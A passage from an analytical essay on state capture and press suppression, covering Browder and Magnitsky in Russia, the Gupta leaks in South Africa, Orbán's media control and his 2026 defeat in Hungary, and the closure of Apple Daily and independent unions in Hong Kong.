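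Browder publicly defended the case against Khodorkovsky. On 13 November 2005, border officials refused to let him in when he flew back to Moscow. The Moscow Times' *Browder Barred as a Security Threat* reported that a Foreign Ministry letter cited a law against foreigners who threaten national security, public order or public health. At the time, Hermitage was challenging the ownership structure of Surgutneftegaz, a Kremlin-friendly oil company. Some investors suspected a connection, but nobody proved it. In Euromoney's *Q&A*, Browder said he did not know who was responsible. In a later talk, recorded in Chatham House's *Hermitage Capital, the Russian State*, he said the other tycoons had come to terms with Putin after Khodorkovsky's arrest, so Putin no longer had a reason to welcome attacks on them. Browder has an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the earlier pattern of officials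 acting on his stories when it suited them.

British diplomats protested, and fund managers called the decision self-defeating. Yet Hermitage's investments rose by 43 per cent in the four months after his exclusion, in line with the Russian stock market. Foreign investors had not visibly punished the government for expelling the best-known of them.

The consequences for Browder's associates in Russia were worse. The European Court of Human Rights' *Magnitskiy and Others v. Russia* (2019) sets out the sequence:

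1. In June 2007 police searched the offices of Hermitage's advisers and of Firestone Duncan, a firm that gave Hermitage's companies legal and tax advice. They took away corporate documents and seals.
2. Hermitage later discovered that somebody had transferred three of its Russian companies to a new owner without its knowledge.
3. In December the new managers claimed that the companies had made no profit in 2006, and tax officials approved a refund of 5.4 billion roubles, about $230 million.
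4. Sergei Magnitsky, who headed Firestone Duncan's tax practice, investigated the refund. In June 2008 he gave a state investigator evidence that implicated two police officers, and he later discussed Hermitage's complaints with journalists.
5. Police arrested him that November on charges of helping Browder's companies to evade tax. He died in custody on 16 November 2009.

The court held that Russia had violated Magnitsky's right to life and had failed to investigate his death properly. The BBC's *Magnitsky wins Russian rights battle 10 years after his death* reports that the court also found that the authorities had not justified keeping him in custody for so long, although Russia's justice ministry stressed that the court found nothing wrong with his arrest. The United States passed the Magnitsky Act in 2012 and used it to ban officials linked to his death from entering the country and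 to freeze their assets (The Moscow Times, 2019). Exposure thus led to penalties for individuals, but Russia did not accept responsibility. In 2013, more than three years after Magnitsky died, a Russian court convicted him of tax evasion.

The condition for deterrence helps explain this. Suppose the president now supports the oil executive's plan, so the chance of enforcement falls to zero, and the company no longer borrows abroad, so foreign banks' disapproval would cost him only $5 million. Even if the *Financial Times* gives the story full coverage, his expected cost is

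0.9 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.5

million dollars, against a gain of $50 million. More articles could raise both probabilities to 100 per cent, and the total would still be only $10 million. The informant's risk has also changed. In 2000 Browder's researcher could safely buy a database on the street, but after 2009 anyone in Russia who considered helping him had Magnitsky's death to think about.

### Reporting from exile

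The government also gradually tightened its control over the Russian press. A 2014 law limited foreign ownership of media companies to 20 per cent, and the *Financial Times* and the owner of *The Wall Street Journal* sold their shares in *Vedomosti* the next year. In 2020 several of its senior editors resigned, accusing a new editor-in-chief of censorship. The newspaper is still published, but without the owners and editors who had made it independent.

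Parliament created the "foreign agent" label in 2012 for organisations that received foreign money and engaged in politics, and extended it to media in 2017. Outlets with the label must display it on everything they publish. In 2021 the authorities applied the label to Meduza, a Russian news site based in Latvia, and most of its advertisers left. A harsher label, "undesirable", makes it an offence for Russians to take part in an organisation's work and can expose its donors to prosecution. The authorities have given both labels to The Moscow Times, whose journalists continue to publish from outside the country.

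Many more journalists left after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and parliament introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for "false information" about the army. TV Rain, an independent television channel, and former staff of *Novaya Gazeta* set up newsrooms abroad. Russians can still reach exiled media through YouTube, Telegram and software that gets around website blocks, although the government has made this harder. Foreign reporters also face greater danger. In March 2023 security officers arrested Evan Gershkovich of *The Wall Street Journal*, and a court later sentenced him to 16 years for espionage, a charge he and his newspaper denied. He came home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, and his colleagues continue their investigations from abroad.

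These newsrooms still find and publish, from abroad, facts that the Kremlin wants hidden. Their reporters depend on leaked records and on sources in Russia who risk prison. Company records have become harder to obtain because in March 2022 the government began allowing firms to withhold information that might expose them to sanctions. It is not known how often the exiles' reporting changes a company's behaviour, but they have lost most of the audience that mattered in 2000, because Western sanctions and Russia's own restrictions have largely cut Russian companies off from Western investors. Those investors can no longer put pressure on companies by threatening to withhold money.

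In July 2023 Putin placed the Russian businesses of the brewer Carlsberg and the dairy company Danone under temporary state management. Newspapers around the world covered the seizures, and Carlsberg's chief executive publicly accused Russia of stealing the company's business. Despite the coverage, neither company regained its old position, and by the end of 2024 both had sold their Russian operations.

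## South Africa and Hungary: capture while elections remain contested

In South Africa and Hungary, friends of the ruler took over much of the state while opposition parties could still win elections. Jacob Zuma, South Africa's president from 2009, lost office in 2018 when his own party turned against him. Voters removed Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010, in April 2026. Journalists had been exposing corruption around both men for years before they lost power, so publicity alone cannot explain the timing of either man's fall.

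### How the Guptas used the South African state

Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta, three brothers from India, owned companies in computing, mining and the media. Zuma's son Duduzane was their business partner. They turned influence over appointments into money in five steps:

1. The president appointed a minister who was friendly to the family.
2. The minister filled the board of a state company.
3. The board chose the company's executives.
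4. The executives gave a contract to a supplier that had agreed to pay a Gupta associate a commission.
5. The associate moved the commission through shell companies, often abroad.

In 2014 the state freight company, Transnet, ordered 1,064 locomotives. Leaked documents later showed that on part of the order a Chinese manufacturer was paying a Gupta-linked intermediary about a fifth of the price, or 10 million rand on a 50 million rand locomotive. In 2015 Transnet's chief executive, Brian Molefe, moved to the state electricity company, Eskom. In 2016 Eskom paid a Gupta coal company about 600 million rand in advance, just as that company was struggling to complete its purchase of a mine.

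The finance ministry was harder to take over. In December 2015 Zuma dismissed the finance minister and appointed a little-known member of parliament, but the rand fell so sharply that he had to replace the new minister within four days. In March 2016 the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said that one of the Guptas had offered him the minister's job and that he had refused. The family denied this. The State Capture Commission's *Part IV Vol. 1*, from the judicial inquiry that later investigated the Guptas, lists one chapter on the "capture" of Eskom and another on the "attempted capture" of the Treasury.

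Zuma also removed the country's chief prosecutor, and the damage to the prosecution service outlasted his presidency. The State Capture Commission's *Part VI Vol. 3* devotes a chapter to how Zuma carried out the removal.

The Guptas owned a newspaper, *The New Age*, and a television news channel. State bodies, including the department of water and sanitation, helped to pay for the newspaper, according to TimesLIVE's *Cost of Gupta state capture rises to R57bn* (2021). But the family did not own most of the country's commercial press.

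### How the emails reached reporters

Thuli Madonsela's report on the Guptas was published in November 2016, just after she left office as Public Protector, when Zuma gave up an attempt to block it. The Public Protector is an ombudsman whose remedies bind the government unless a court sets them aside. Madonsela's remedy was a judicial inquiry, and Zuma went to court again to avoid appointing one. By then reporters knew a good deal about the family but had few of its internal records.

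A man code-named Stan had such records on a hard drive. Munusamy (2018), in *Day of intrigue as story of how Gupta emails were leaked*, reported that the drive came from the Guptas' own firm, Sahara Computers. Stan had kept it for months because he did not know whom to trust. On 13 February 2017 he met Brian Currin, a human rights lawyer, and asked for help getting his family out of the country. Daily Maverick reported Currin's later testimony to the inquiry about what they did next.

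Stan left the original drive and a copy with a friend and gave Currin two CDs with some of its contents. Mark Heywood, an activist, kept another copy and suggested taking the material to Branko Brkic, the editor of *Daily Maverick*, an online newspaper. Brkic brought in amaBhungane, a non-profit newsroom that had been investigating the Guptas for years. Currin took sworn statements from Stan and a second source, "John", to make the emails more useful as evidence. Stan insisted that nobody publish anything until the sources and their families were safely abroad, where they would need money to live on. The reporters planned to start publishing in about September.

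Somebody they trusted secretly made a copy and passed about 650 emails to two other newspapers, which began publishing on 28 May while both sources were still in the country. *The #GuptaLeaks revealed* (Brümmer, Sole and Brkic, 2017) says the culprits hoped to persuade the executive of the governing party, the African National Congress (ANC), to remove Zuma at once, but it did not. On 1 June the two newsrooms began publishing their own stories from between 100,000 and 200,000 emails. They also announced that they had all the sources' material and had sent a full copy abroad, so that nobody could hope to stop the story by silencing Stan and John.

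The reporters then shared the material with competitors, and in November they opened it to journalists in other countries, according to PPLAAF (2017), an organisation that protects African whistleblowers. This made the story almost impossible to suppress, because a government would have had to silence every newsroom that held the emails. But each new copy also gave one more person the chance to betray the sources. Stan and John fled in a hurry, and in 2018 they were still living at a secret address abroad.

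The original drive reached the inquiry in 2018 by way of Nairobi, where American investigators copied a clone of it. The drive had been damaged, but the inquiry's experts recovered 99.9 per cent of its contents.

### The unions' change of side

COSATU, South Africa's largest trade union federation, had a formal alliance with the ANC and helped Zuma become the party's leader in 2007. For years its leaders punished his critics within the federation. The metalworkers' union NUMSA, COSATU's biggest member, called on Zuma to resign in December 2013, and COSATU expelled it in November 2014. In March 2015 COSATU also dismissed its general secretary, Zwelinzima Vavi, who had often denounced corruption. The state did not choose COSATU's leaders, so COSATU was not a captured union. But the alliance gave those leaders access to ministers and a path into parliament, and they could lose both by attacking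 the president.

They turned against him after he dismissed a respected finance minister, Pravin Gordhan, at the end of March 2017. Within days COSATU told Zuma to resign. Workers booed him at its May Day rally, which broke up before he could speak, and on 27 September its members held a one-day national strike against state capture and job losses. COSATU called for his resignation almost two months before the first leaked email appeared, so the leak cannot have caused the demand.

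The strike did not force Zuma out. COSATU probably had more influence inside the ANC, where it backed Cyril Ramaphosa, a former mineworkers' leader, to succeed him. Solidarity, a smaller union outside the alliance, went to court with two opposition parties to challenge Molefe's return to Eskom after a spell in parliament. In January 2018 judges set aside his reappointment and ordered him to repay pension money.

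### How Zuma lost office

Parliament could have removed Zuma in August 2017, after two months of stories from the leak. In a secret ballot, 177 members voted for a motion of no confidence and 198 against. At least two dozen ANC members must have voted to remove their own president, but most voted to keep him.

In December Ramaphosa won the ANC leadership, beating Zuma's preferred successor, Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, by 179 votes out of about 4,700. Daily Maverick's *The #GuptaLeaks, five years later* (2022) argues that the emails made it impossible for anyone in the ANC to claim ignorance and gave new energy to Ramaphosa's anti-corruption campaign. The editors were judging their own work, and the result was too close to confirm their claim. Ramaphosa would have lost if 90 delegates had switched, so COSATU's support, the ANC's defeats in several large cities in 2016 or the late arrival of votes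 from one province could each have decided it too.

The ANC's executive now told Zuma to resign. He did so on 14 February 2018, the day before a no-confidence vote that his own party had promised to support. In May 2017 the executive had refused to act on the leaked emails. Many more stories had appeared since then, but the party also had a new leader, who could not govern until Zuma left.

### What punishment followed

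In December 2017 a court had finally ordered Zuma to set up Madonsela's inquiry and let the chief justice choose the judge. Raymond Zondo chaired it for four years, heard hundreds of witnesses and produced more than 5,000 pages. He found that the ANC under Zuma had permitted and supported state capture. He estimated that state capture had tainted more than R57 billion of public spending, of which at least R15.5 billion went to the Guptas, according to Mail & Guardian's *R57-billion* (2022).

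In November 2026 the government said it had recovered R17.2 billion, as reported in The Citizen's *R17.2 billion recovered in state capture-related cases*. This is a good return on an inquiry that cost about R1 billion. But the total covers other cases and appears to include unpaid taxes as well as seized assets, so it does not mean the Guptas have paid back what they took.

Few people have gone to prison. Daily Maverick's *Lessons from Zondo teach the Madlanga Commission to catch corrupt cops* (2026) counted three significant convictions that came directly from the inquiry's evidence:

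- Daniel Mthimkhulu, an engineer at the state passenger railway, got 15 years for inventing his qualifications.
- Angelo Agrizzi, an executive who had packed cash bribes for the services company Bosasa, got a 40-year sentence, all of it suspended.
- Vincent Smith, an ANC member of parliament who took Bosasa's money while chairing the committee on prisons, got seven years. Smith had told the inquiry that the money was a loan for his daughter's university fees, according to Daily Maverick's *From Parliament to prison* (2026), but in March 2026 he pleaded guilty.

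None of the three cases concerned the Guptas' own companies. The government's November count is higher, with six cases finished and 15 in court. Zondo's reports led to 218 recommendations for criminal investigation, and prosecutors had finished about a fifth of them or scheduled them for trial by March 2025, according to SAnews' *Significant progress made in implementing State Capture Commission recommendations*.

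Zuma did go to prison in 2021, but for refusing to testify to the inquiry. He served about two months of a 15-month sentence, and more than 350 people died in the riots that followed his arrest. His trial over a 1990s arms deal is due to start on 1 February 2027. In May 2026 a judge found that he was deliberately delaying the trial and ruled that it must go ahead whatever further applications he makes, according to The Citizen's *Court finds Zuma has been deliberately delaying arms deal trial* (2026). Atul and Rajesh Gupta were arrested in the United Arab Emirates in 2022, but a court there refused to extradite them.

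Companies with foreign clients and regulators suffered sooner. As in Russia around 2000, exposure hurt most when its targets needed something from foreigners. South Africa's four largest banks had closed the Guptas' accounts by mid-2016, a year before the leak. The British public relations firm Bell Pottinger, which had run a racially divisive campaign for the family, lost its clients and collapsed in September 2017. The consultancy McKinsey and the software company SAP later paid large penalties to settle American bribery cases. The United States froze the Gupta brothers' assets in 2019 under a wider version of the law named after Sergei Magnitsky.

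A newer inquiry suggests that the delay between exposure and punishment depends partly on how an inquiry is designed. The Madlanga Commission has been examining a provincial police chief's claims, made in July 2025, that organised crime had infiltrated the police. Suspensions, arrests and prosecutions followed within months of its first hearings, whereas most witnesses at the Zondo Commission waited years for anyone to act on their evidence.

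Some of the weaknesses that the Guptas exploited remain. Zondo warned in 2023 that parliament would still be unable to stop another family like them. He had also recommended an independent agency to fight corruption in public procurement, but Grange (2026), in *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report*, found that it still did not exist. According to the aggregator Head Topics, in *South Africa Recovers R17.2 Billion in State Capture Assets Amid Legal Wins*, the Constitutional Court has since struck down the 2024 procurement law, so the government needs a new one.

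People who report corruption also remain in danger. Babita Deokaran, a senior finance official in the health department of Gauteng province, questioned suspicious payments at Tembisa Hospital, near Johannesburg, in August 2021. Within weeks gunmen shot her dead outside her home. Six men pleaded guilty in 2023 and were sentenced to prison, but their trial did not establish who had paid for the murder. After her death, News24 reporters searched her emails and phone and published what she had found. By November 2026 a curator was selling property seized from Hangwani Morgan Maumela, the alleged leader of the looting at the hospital, including a Ferrari that fetched R10.1 million, according to The Citizen's *In case you missed it* (2026). Stan and John had a lawyer, a team of reporters and money to leave the country, whereas Deokaran had raised her concerns with her superiors and stayed at work.

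### How Orbán's allies acquired the Hungarian media

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Dragomir describes how, within months, it created a media authority whose president had a nine-year term and whose council members all owed their places to Fidesz votes. Fidesz loyalists also took over public broadcasting.

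Orbán's allies took over private outlets mostly by buying them. In October 2016 the Austrian owner of *Népszabadság*, the largest opposition daily, suspended the paper without warning. He cited its losses, but it had just published embarrassing stories about a minister and the head of the central bank. Less than three weeks later he sold its publisher to a company linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend from Orbán's home village who had grown very rich on public contracts. By 2017 Orbán's allies also owned every county newspaper.

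Orbán's government could reward friendly media owners openly, whereas Montesinos had paid Peru's television owners in secret. State bodies and private firms that depended on government contracts moved their advertising from critical outlets to loyal ones. In November 2018 the owners of nearly 500 outlets brought them together under one foundation, KESMA, most by donating their companies. The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from competition law. Owners who give away profitable businesses on the same day are not competing with one another, so most of the market no longer had the protection that Besley and Prat attribute to a large number of independent outlets.

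In December 2023 parliament also created the Sovereignty Protection Office. Its staff could investigate anyone they suspected of serving foreign interests, demand documents and publish their conclusions. They could not impose fines, but nobody could appeal against their conclusions. In 2024 they investigated Átlátszó, an investigative news site, and the Hungarian branch of Transparency International. A bill introduced in May 2025 would have allowed the government to blacklist organisations on the office's advice and cut off much of their funding, but Fidesz postponed the vote after large protests.

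### What stayed outside

Captured outlets dominated radio, regional newspapers and much of television, but a group of online newsrooms stayed independent. When the editor of Index, the most popular news site, lost his job in 2020, more than 70 of his colleagues resigned. They founded Telex with donations from tens of thousands of readers. Because the site had never received government advertising, the government could not put financial pressure on it by withdrawing any. Hungarians can also assign 1 per cent of their income tax to a non-profit organisation, and several investigative newsrooms raised money that way. The 2025 bill would have cut off this income for any newsroom the government blacklisted.

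The chain of events that did Orbán most harm began on 2 February 2024, when the news site 444 reported that President Katalin Novák, his ally, had pardoned a man who had helped to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned eight days later. So did Judit Varga, who had approved the pardon as justice minister and was about to lead Fidesz's campaign for the European Parliament. Varga's former husband, Péter Magyar, a lawyer who had held well-paid posts at state companies, then denounced the government in an interview on Partizán, a YouTube channel funded largely by its viewers. The interview drew about two million views in a country of fewer than ten million people.

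After the interview, Magyar released a secret recording of Varga in which she said that a minister's aides had tampered with evidence in a corruption case. Prosecutors charged nobody over it. But within four months of the interview, Magyar's party, Tisza, had won 30 per cent of the vote in the European election.

### The election of April 2026

Tisza won Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 with 53.18 per cent of the vote to Fidesz's 38.61 per cent, according to the official count cited in CGTN's *NEO confirms landslide Tisza Party victory in Hungary election* (2026). It took 141 of the 199 seats, a figure that Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) confirms. Fidesz and its ally kept 52 seats. Turnout was 79.6 per cent, the highest since the end of communism, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm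 supermajority for Tisza* (2026).

Tisza's majority was so large partly because the electoral rules that Fidesz wrote in 2011 favour the largest party. The rules had helped Fidesz just as much in 2022, when it won 135 seats with 54 per cent of the vote.

Independent news sites cannot be the whole explanation, because most of them were already publishing in 2022, when Fidesz won easily. Inflation then passed 25 per cent in early 2023, output barely grew for three years, and before the 2026 vote commentators mostly attributed Orbán's weakness to high prices and poor public services. The opposition in 2022 was a shared list of six parties with little in common, but in 2026 most opponents of Fidesz gathered behind Tisza, whose leader had spent two years touring small towns where people rarely saw independent news. No study has yet separated these causes. The media's clearest contribution came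 earlier. Without 444's report there would probably have been no resignation for Magyar to respond to, and Partizán gave him a national audience within a day, when he had no party.

Kun.uz's *Hungary’s Tisza Party wins parliamentary majority in election setback for Orbán* reports that on election night Magyar called on the president, the chief prosecutor and the heads of the media authority and the audit office to resign. KESMA's titles belong to a private foundation, so the election did not change their ownership. The new government can cut off their state advertising, which many of them would struggle to replace, and its two-thirds majority allows it to rewrite the media laws. Poland's government had no such majority after the 2023 election, and Dragomir reports that officials appointed by the previous ruling party resisted changes at Polish public television for months. Tisza can move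 faster, but Fidesz also used a two-thirds majority to capture the media.

### Party, courts or voters

ANC members could remove Zuma and stay in power, and after the losses of 2016 many had reason to think they would lose their seats if they kept him. Orbán's colleagues in Fidesz had no such incentive, since he had led the party for most of its history and it kept winning. Fidesz let Novák go within eight days because her departure protected Orbán.

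South African judges forced a sitting president to accept an inquiry and later jailed him for defying it. They could not prosecute anyone, so their independence did little to speed up criminal trials. Hungarian judges sometimes ruled against the government, but a chief prosecutor elected by Fidesz's majority decided which corruption cases reached them.

That left Hungarians with elections and penalties from abroad, and the penalties proved unreliable. In December 2022 the European Union suspended €6.3 billion in funding over corruption and weak legal safeguards. A year later the European Commission released €10.2 billion of other blocked money after Hungary changed its rules on judges. The release came one day before a summit at which the EU needed Orbán not to veto membership talks with Ukraine. In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Antal Rogán, the minister whose aides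 Varga had accused, and a new administration lifted them in April.

Voters can remove a whole government, but they weigh corruption against everything else they care about. In South Africa's 2024 election, the ANC lost its majority for the first time since apartheid ended, but nearly 15 per cent of voters chose a new party led by Zuma.

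## Hong Kong since 2020: closing a free press and independent unions by law

Unlike Hungarians, who could vote out a government that had captured most of their media, people in Hong Kong have never been able to vote out theirs, because a committee dominated by Beijing's supporters chooses the city's chief executive. But after Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, the city kept its own courts, a combative press and unions that could strike. In February 2019 the government proposed a law that would have let it send suspects to mainland China for trial. Jimmy Lai, the founder of the pro-democracy newspaper *Apple Daily*, used the paper to urge people to protest. After months of huge and sometimes violent demonstrations, the government withdrew the bill.

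Beijing responded with a national security law in June 2020. Eighteen months later, *Apple Daily*, the news site Stand News, the main teachers' union and the independent union confederation had all closed.

### A crime and a freezing power

China's national legislature passed Hong Kong's national security law on 30 June 2020, and the Hong Kong government brought it into force at 11 p.m. that day, according to the government's *National security law rules gazetted* (2020). The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The chief executive selects the judges who may hear these cases, and the justice secretary can order a trial without a jury. The *Hong Kong National Security Law* also includes a promise to protect freedom of the press and of association.

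In Russia around 2000, Bill Browder took his findings to foreign newspapers because their readers could punish companies for misconduct. Article 29 of Hong Kong's National Security Law makes it a crime to ask a foreign country to impose sanctions on Hong Kong or China, so a publisher there who openly seeks them now risks prison, even if every fact in the newspaper is true.

Rules that took effect a week after the law also let the secretary for security freeze property by written notice, without a court order, if he has reasonable grounds to suspect that it is connected with a national security offence.

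### How *Apple Daily* ran out of usable money

Police arrested Lai in August 2020 and raided his newsroom. Readers responded by buying the paper, which printed more than half a million copies the next day, several times its usual run.

On 14 May 2021 John Lee, the security secretary, froze Lai's shares in Next Digital, the paper's parent company, and the local bank accounts of three other companies he owned. Next Digital's chief executive told the South China Morning Post that the company was operating normally (*Hong Kong authorities freeze nearly HK$500 million in assets*). Lee also wrote to Lai and to branches of HSBC and Citibank, threatening up to seven years in prison for any dealings with Lai's accounts (Roantree, 2021, *HK's Apple Daily to shut within days, says Jimmy Lai adviser*).

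The paper kept publishing after this attack on its owner's wealth, but it closed after the next one. On 17 June more than 500 police officers raided the newsroom and arrested five executives, and Lee froze about HK$18 million ($2.3 million) belonging to the three subsidiaries that ran the paper and its website. Lai's aide Mark Simon said the company had $50 million in the bank but could not pay its reporters or suppliers (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). He also told Roantree that vendors' payments into the company's accounts had bounced. The paper asked Lee to release enough money for wages. On 23 June police arrested its main editorial writer, and *Apple Daily* printed its last issue the next day.

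The government denies that the freeze killed the company. That September, the Hong Kong Security Bureau's *Security Bureau clarifies key facts to prevent members of the public* pointed out that Next Digital had reported HK$520 million of working capital in the spring, enough for 18 months, and had repaid HK$150 million to Lai ahead of schedule. The accounts frozen in June held only about 3 per cent of the group's working capital, but they belonged to the companies that published the paper, which helps explain the closure. The Macau Daily Times' *Apple Daily parent company board resigns, plans to liquidate* reported that Next Digital's board said it could no longer legally pay the paper's staff, buy ink or keep the electricity on. Banks had little reason to test whether the board was right, because a mistake could send their own employees to prison.

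Fear for the staff also contributed to the closure. Reporters had received threatening phone calls, and the arrests had shown that writing an editorial could lead to a national security charge. Because the freeze and the arrests happened at about the same time, nobody can say whether either alone would have closed the paper.

The last four directors resigned on 5 September. In a statement quoted by the South China Morning Post, they said that "a company can be forced into liquidation without the involvement of the courts". Later that month a judge dismissed an application from Lai over his frozen shares, and the financial secretary asked a court to wind up the company. Six senior employees confirmed guilty pleas in November 2022, but the first trial over the paper's articles reached a verdict only in December 2025, four and a half years after the paper closed.

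Peru's government paid television owners millions of dollars for their silence, but the Hong Kong government could close an outlet with little more than a police raid and a letter freezing its bank accounts. Payments from readers had protected newsrooms in Hungary, where the government applied pressure mainly through advertising money, but they cannot help a newspaper whose accounts are frozen.

### Stand News and the 2024 law

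Stand News, a non-profit site funded by donations, lasted six months longer. On 29 December 2021 police raided its office, arrested current and former editors and directors, and froze HK$61 million. The site closed the same day. Citizen News, a smaller site that police had not raided, closed within a week, saying it could no longer keep its staff safe.

Prosecutors pursued Stand News under a colonial-era sedition law instead of the national security law. In August 2024 a court convicted two of its former editors and ruled that 11 articles were seditious. Prosecutors normally had six months to bring a sedition charge, but the judge treated the articles as one continuing conspiracy, so the period began only when the site closed, according to Bernacchi Chambers' *HKSAR v Best Pencil (Hong Kong) Ltd*. An editor therefore could not assume that an old article was safe. JURIST's *Hong Kong court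 convicts two former Stand News journalists of sedition* (2024) reported Amnesty International's prediction that journalists would "think twice about what they write".

By then Hong Kong's legislature, which no longer had an opposition, had unanimously passed its own security law. The Safeguarding National Security Ordinance of March 2024 raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if the offender worked with an "external force". The government had also strengthened its power to freeze assets. Since a change in December 2023, a freezing notice stays in force until legal proceedings end, which took years for the defendants in the *Apple Daily* case. China Daily (2023) reported that officials described the change as a technical amendment.

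### The rise and dissolution of the unions

Hong Kong registered 13 new trade unions in 2018, 25 in 2019 and 496 in 2020, raising the total from about 900 to more than 1,400. The rush began in December 2019, when the registry received 109 of the 135 applications filed between June and December, according to Human Resources Online. Protesters wanted to be able to call strikes, and registered unions could also vote for some legislators and some members of the committee that picks the chief executive. Seven people are enough to form a union, so the movement was weaker than these figures suggest.

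In February 2020 one of the new unions led thousands of hospital workers in a five-day strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, where Covid-19 was spreading. The government closed most of the crossings during the strike but denied that it was giving in. It may have intended to close them anyway, but the workers had shown that they could disrupt a service the city badly needed.

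The Professional Teachers' Union was much older and had about 95,000 members. On 31 July 2021 Chinese state media called it a tumour that had to be removed, and within hours the Education Bureau cut ties with the union. No court had ordered it to close, but on 10 August it announced that it would dissolve. On 3 October delegates of the Confederation of Trade Unions, the main federation independent of Beijing, voted to disband it, also without a court order, after its leaders reported threats to members' safety.

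Officials used the law directly against the small speech therapists' union. Police arrested its leaders in July 2021 over illustrated children's books in which sheep defend their village against wolves. The next day, the registrar of unions demanded full details of the union's part in two public meetings in January 2020, according to the International Trade Union Confederation's *Government abusing powers in order to dismantle the independent trade union movement*. The confederation is an ally of the unions concerned. In 2022, a court convicted five of the leaders of sedition and sentenced each to 19 months in prison.

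Better-known organisers went to prison for political activity outside the workplace, but their unions still lost them. Carol Ng, who had chaired the confederation, and Winnie Yu, who had led the hospital strike, were sentenced in 2024 for their part in an unofficial opposition primary. Lee Cheuk-yan, the confederation's former general secretary, had chaired the group that organised the city's annual vigil for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. In August 2026 a court convicted him of inciting subversion, and he received seven years. The Standard's *Former lawmakers appeal convictions and sentences in subversion case* (2026) reports that the prosecution focused on the group's call for an end to one-party rule, and that Lee has appealed.

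Hong Kong already had a large union federation loyal to Beijing, so its authorities, unlike the occupiers of Norway and the Netherlands, did not need to put their own people in charge of one. That federation kept operating while its rivals dissolved. In 2025 the legislature barred people convicted of national security offences from holding union office and tightened control over foreign donations to unions.

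Workers can still win modest improvements. Since January 2026, part-time employees can qualify for full legal benefits by working 68 hours over four weeks, even if they work very little in one of those weeks. Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor objects in *State of Labour in Hong Kong 2025* (2026) that the rule still excludes many part-time workers. The organisation's founder, who ran the dissolved confederation, now lives abroad, so the organisation can criticise the government but cannot call a strike in Hong Kong.

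### Whether the judges punished journalism

The government maintains that it prosecutes crimes, not journalism. After Lai's conviction on 15 December 2025, the security secretary said that the case had nothing to do with press freedom and that Lai had used *Apple Daily* to spread hatred of the government (Hong Kong Government, 2025).

The judgments support part of this argument. One of the three charges concerned the international lobbying campaign "Stand with Hong Kong". The judges accepted testimony that Lai had met activists at his home in Taipei in January 2020 and wanted them to seek foreign sanctions, and that his assistant had offered money for publicity. Lai denied ever agreeing to request sanctions through the group, but if the testimony is true, he was doing more than running a newspaper.

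The other two charges, conspiracy to publish seditious articles and conspiracy to use *Apple Daily* to request sanctions, depended heavily on what the paper published. Lai said he and the paper had stopped requesting sanctions once the law took effect. According to the Hong Kong Court of First Instance's *Press Summary of the Reasons for Verdict* (2025), the judges decided that the requests had continued in a more "implicit and subtle" form, in editorials, opinion pieces, tweets and online chat shows. Toning down an article was therefore no reliable defence, since a court could still find a request for sanctions in it.

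The staff's sentences are harder to reconcile with the government's position. The six senior employees who pleaded guilty admitted only the charge about using the newspaper to request sanctions. China Daily's *Full text* (2026) of the sentencing judgment shows that the judges treated this as an offence "of a grave nature" and started from a sentence of 15 years. Three editors who did not testify for the prosecution received ten years each, the legal minimum for an offence of that gravity. The three who testified received sentences ranging from six years nine months to seven years three months. Two of the editors serving ten years are seeking leave to appeal, and the court will hear them on 22 January 2027, according to The Standard's *Appeal hearing set for two former Apple Daily editors*.

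The court sentenced Lai, then 78, to 20 years in prison on 9 February 2026, 19 for collusion and one for sedition. In deciding that the collusion was grave, the judges noted that foreign countries had imposed sanctions, and they thought it unrealistic to deny that the defendants had contributed to them. They insisted that they were not punishing anyone for political opinions or for acts before the law existed, though they used the earlier acts as context.

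In the legal commentary *HKSAR v Lai Chee Ying*, Lo (2026) praises the judges' careful reading of the statute but thinks they said too little about how to balance security against rights. The judges also cited security laws in Britain, Australia, Canada and Singapore, but Lo says most of those countries do not make it a crime to request foreign sanctions, at least not in the same way.

The courts sometimes rule against prosecutors. Lai was also serving a sentence for fraud, but an appeal court later overturned that conviction. However, Associated Press' *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 government lawyers asked a court to confiscate assets of his worth more than HK$120 million, including his Next Digital shares, to cut off funding for further crimes.

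Foreign penalties have not changed the policy. The United States sanctioned John Lee in August 2020. He froze *Apple Daily*'s money months later and became Hong Kong's chief executive in 2022.

### What people can still publish

Reporters Without Borders ranked Hong Kong 80th in the world for press freedom in 2021 and 148th in 2022, although it changed its method between those years. In 2024, ITUC rated Hong Kong's labour rights as *No guarantee of rights*, the worst rating it gives to places where the rule of law has not broken down altogether.

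Former *Apple Daily* and Stand News journalists now run small sites from Britain, Taiwan and elsewhere. Like Russia's exiled reporters, they can publish what they like but depend on sources who face prosecution at home. Inside the city, Hong Kong Free Press and a few small Chinese-language outlets still report critically. One of them, The Witness, specialises in the courts. Lai's trial took 156 days and produced an 855-page judgment, so the public can examine the evidence against him in detail, but court reporting reveals much less about officials who are not prosecuted.

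Foreign news organisations still have bureaus in Hong Kong, but their staff need visas. Louise Delmotte, an Associated Press photographer who took pictures of Lai in prison in 2023, failed to get hers renewed, and border officers turned her away when she returned as a visitor in 2024. A Bloomberg reporter lost her visa in 2025. *The New York Times* moved part of its operation to Seoul in 2020, and Radio Free Asia closed its bureau days after the 2024 security law took effect. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* dismissed Selina Cheng weeks after her election to lead the Hong Kong Journalists Association, a registered union. She said an editor had pressed her not to stand, while the newspaper attributed her dismissal to restructuring.

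Financial news has fared better because a financial centre needs investors to trust its information. For example, Next Digital's directors were able to criticise the power to freeze assets in an attachment to an official stock exchange announcement.

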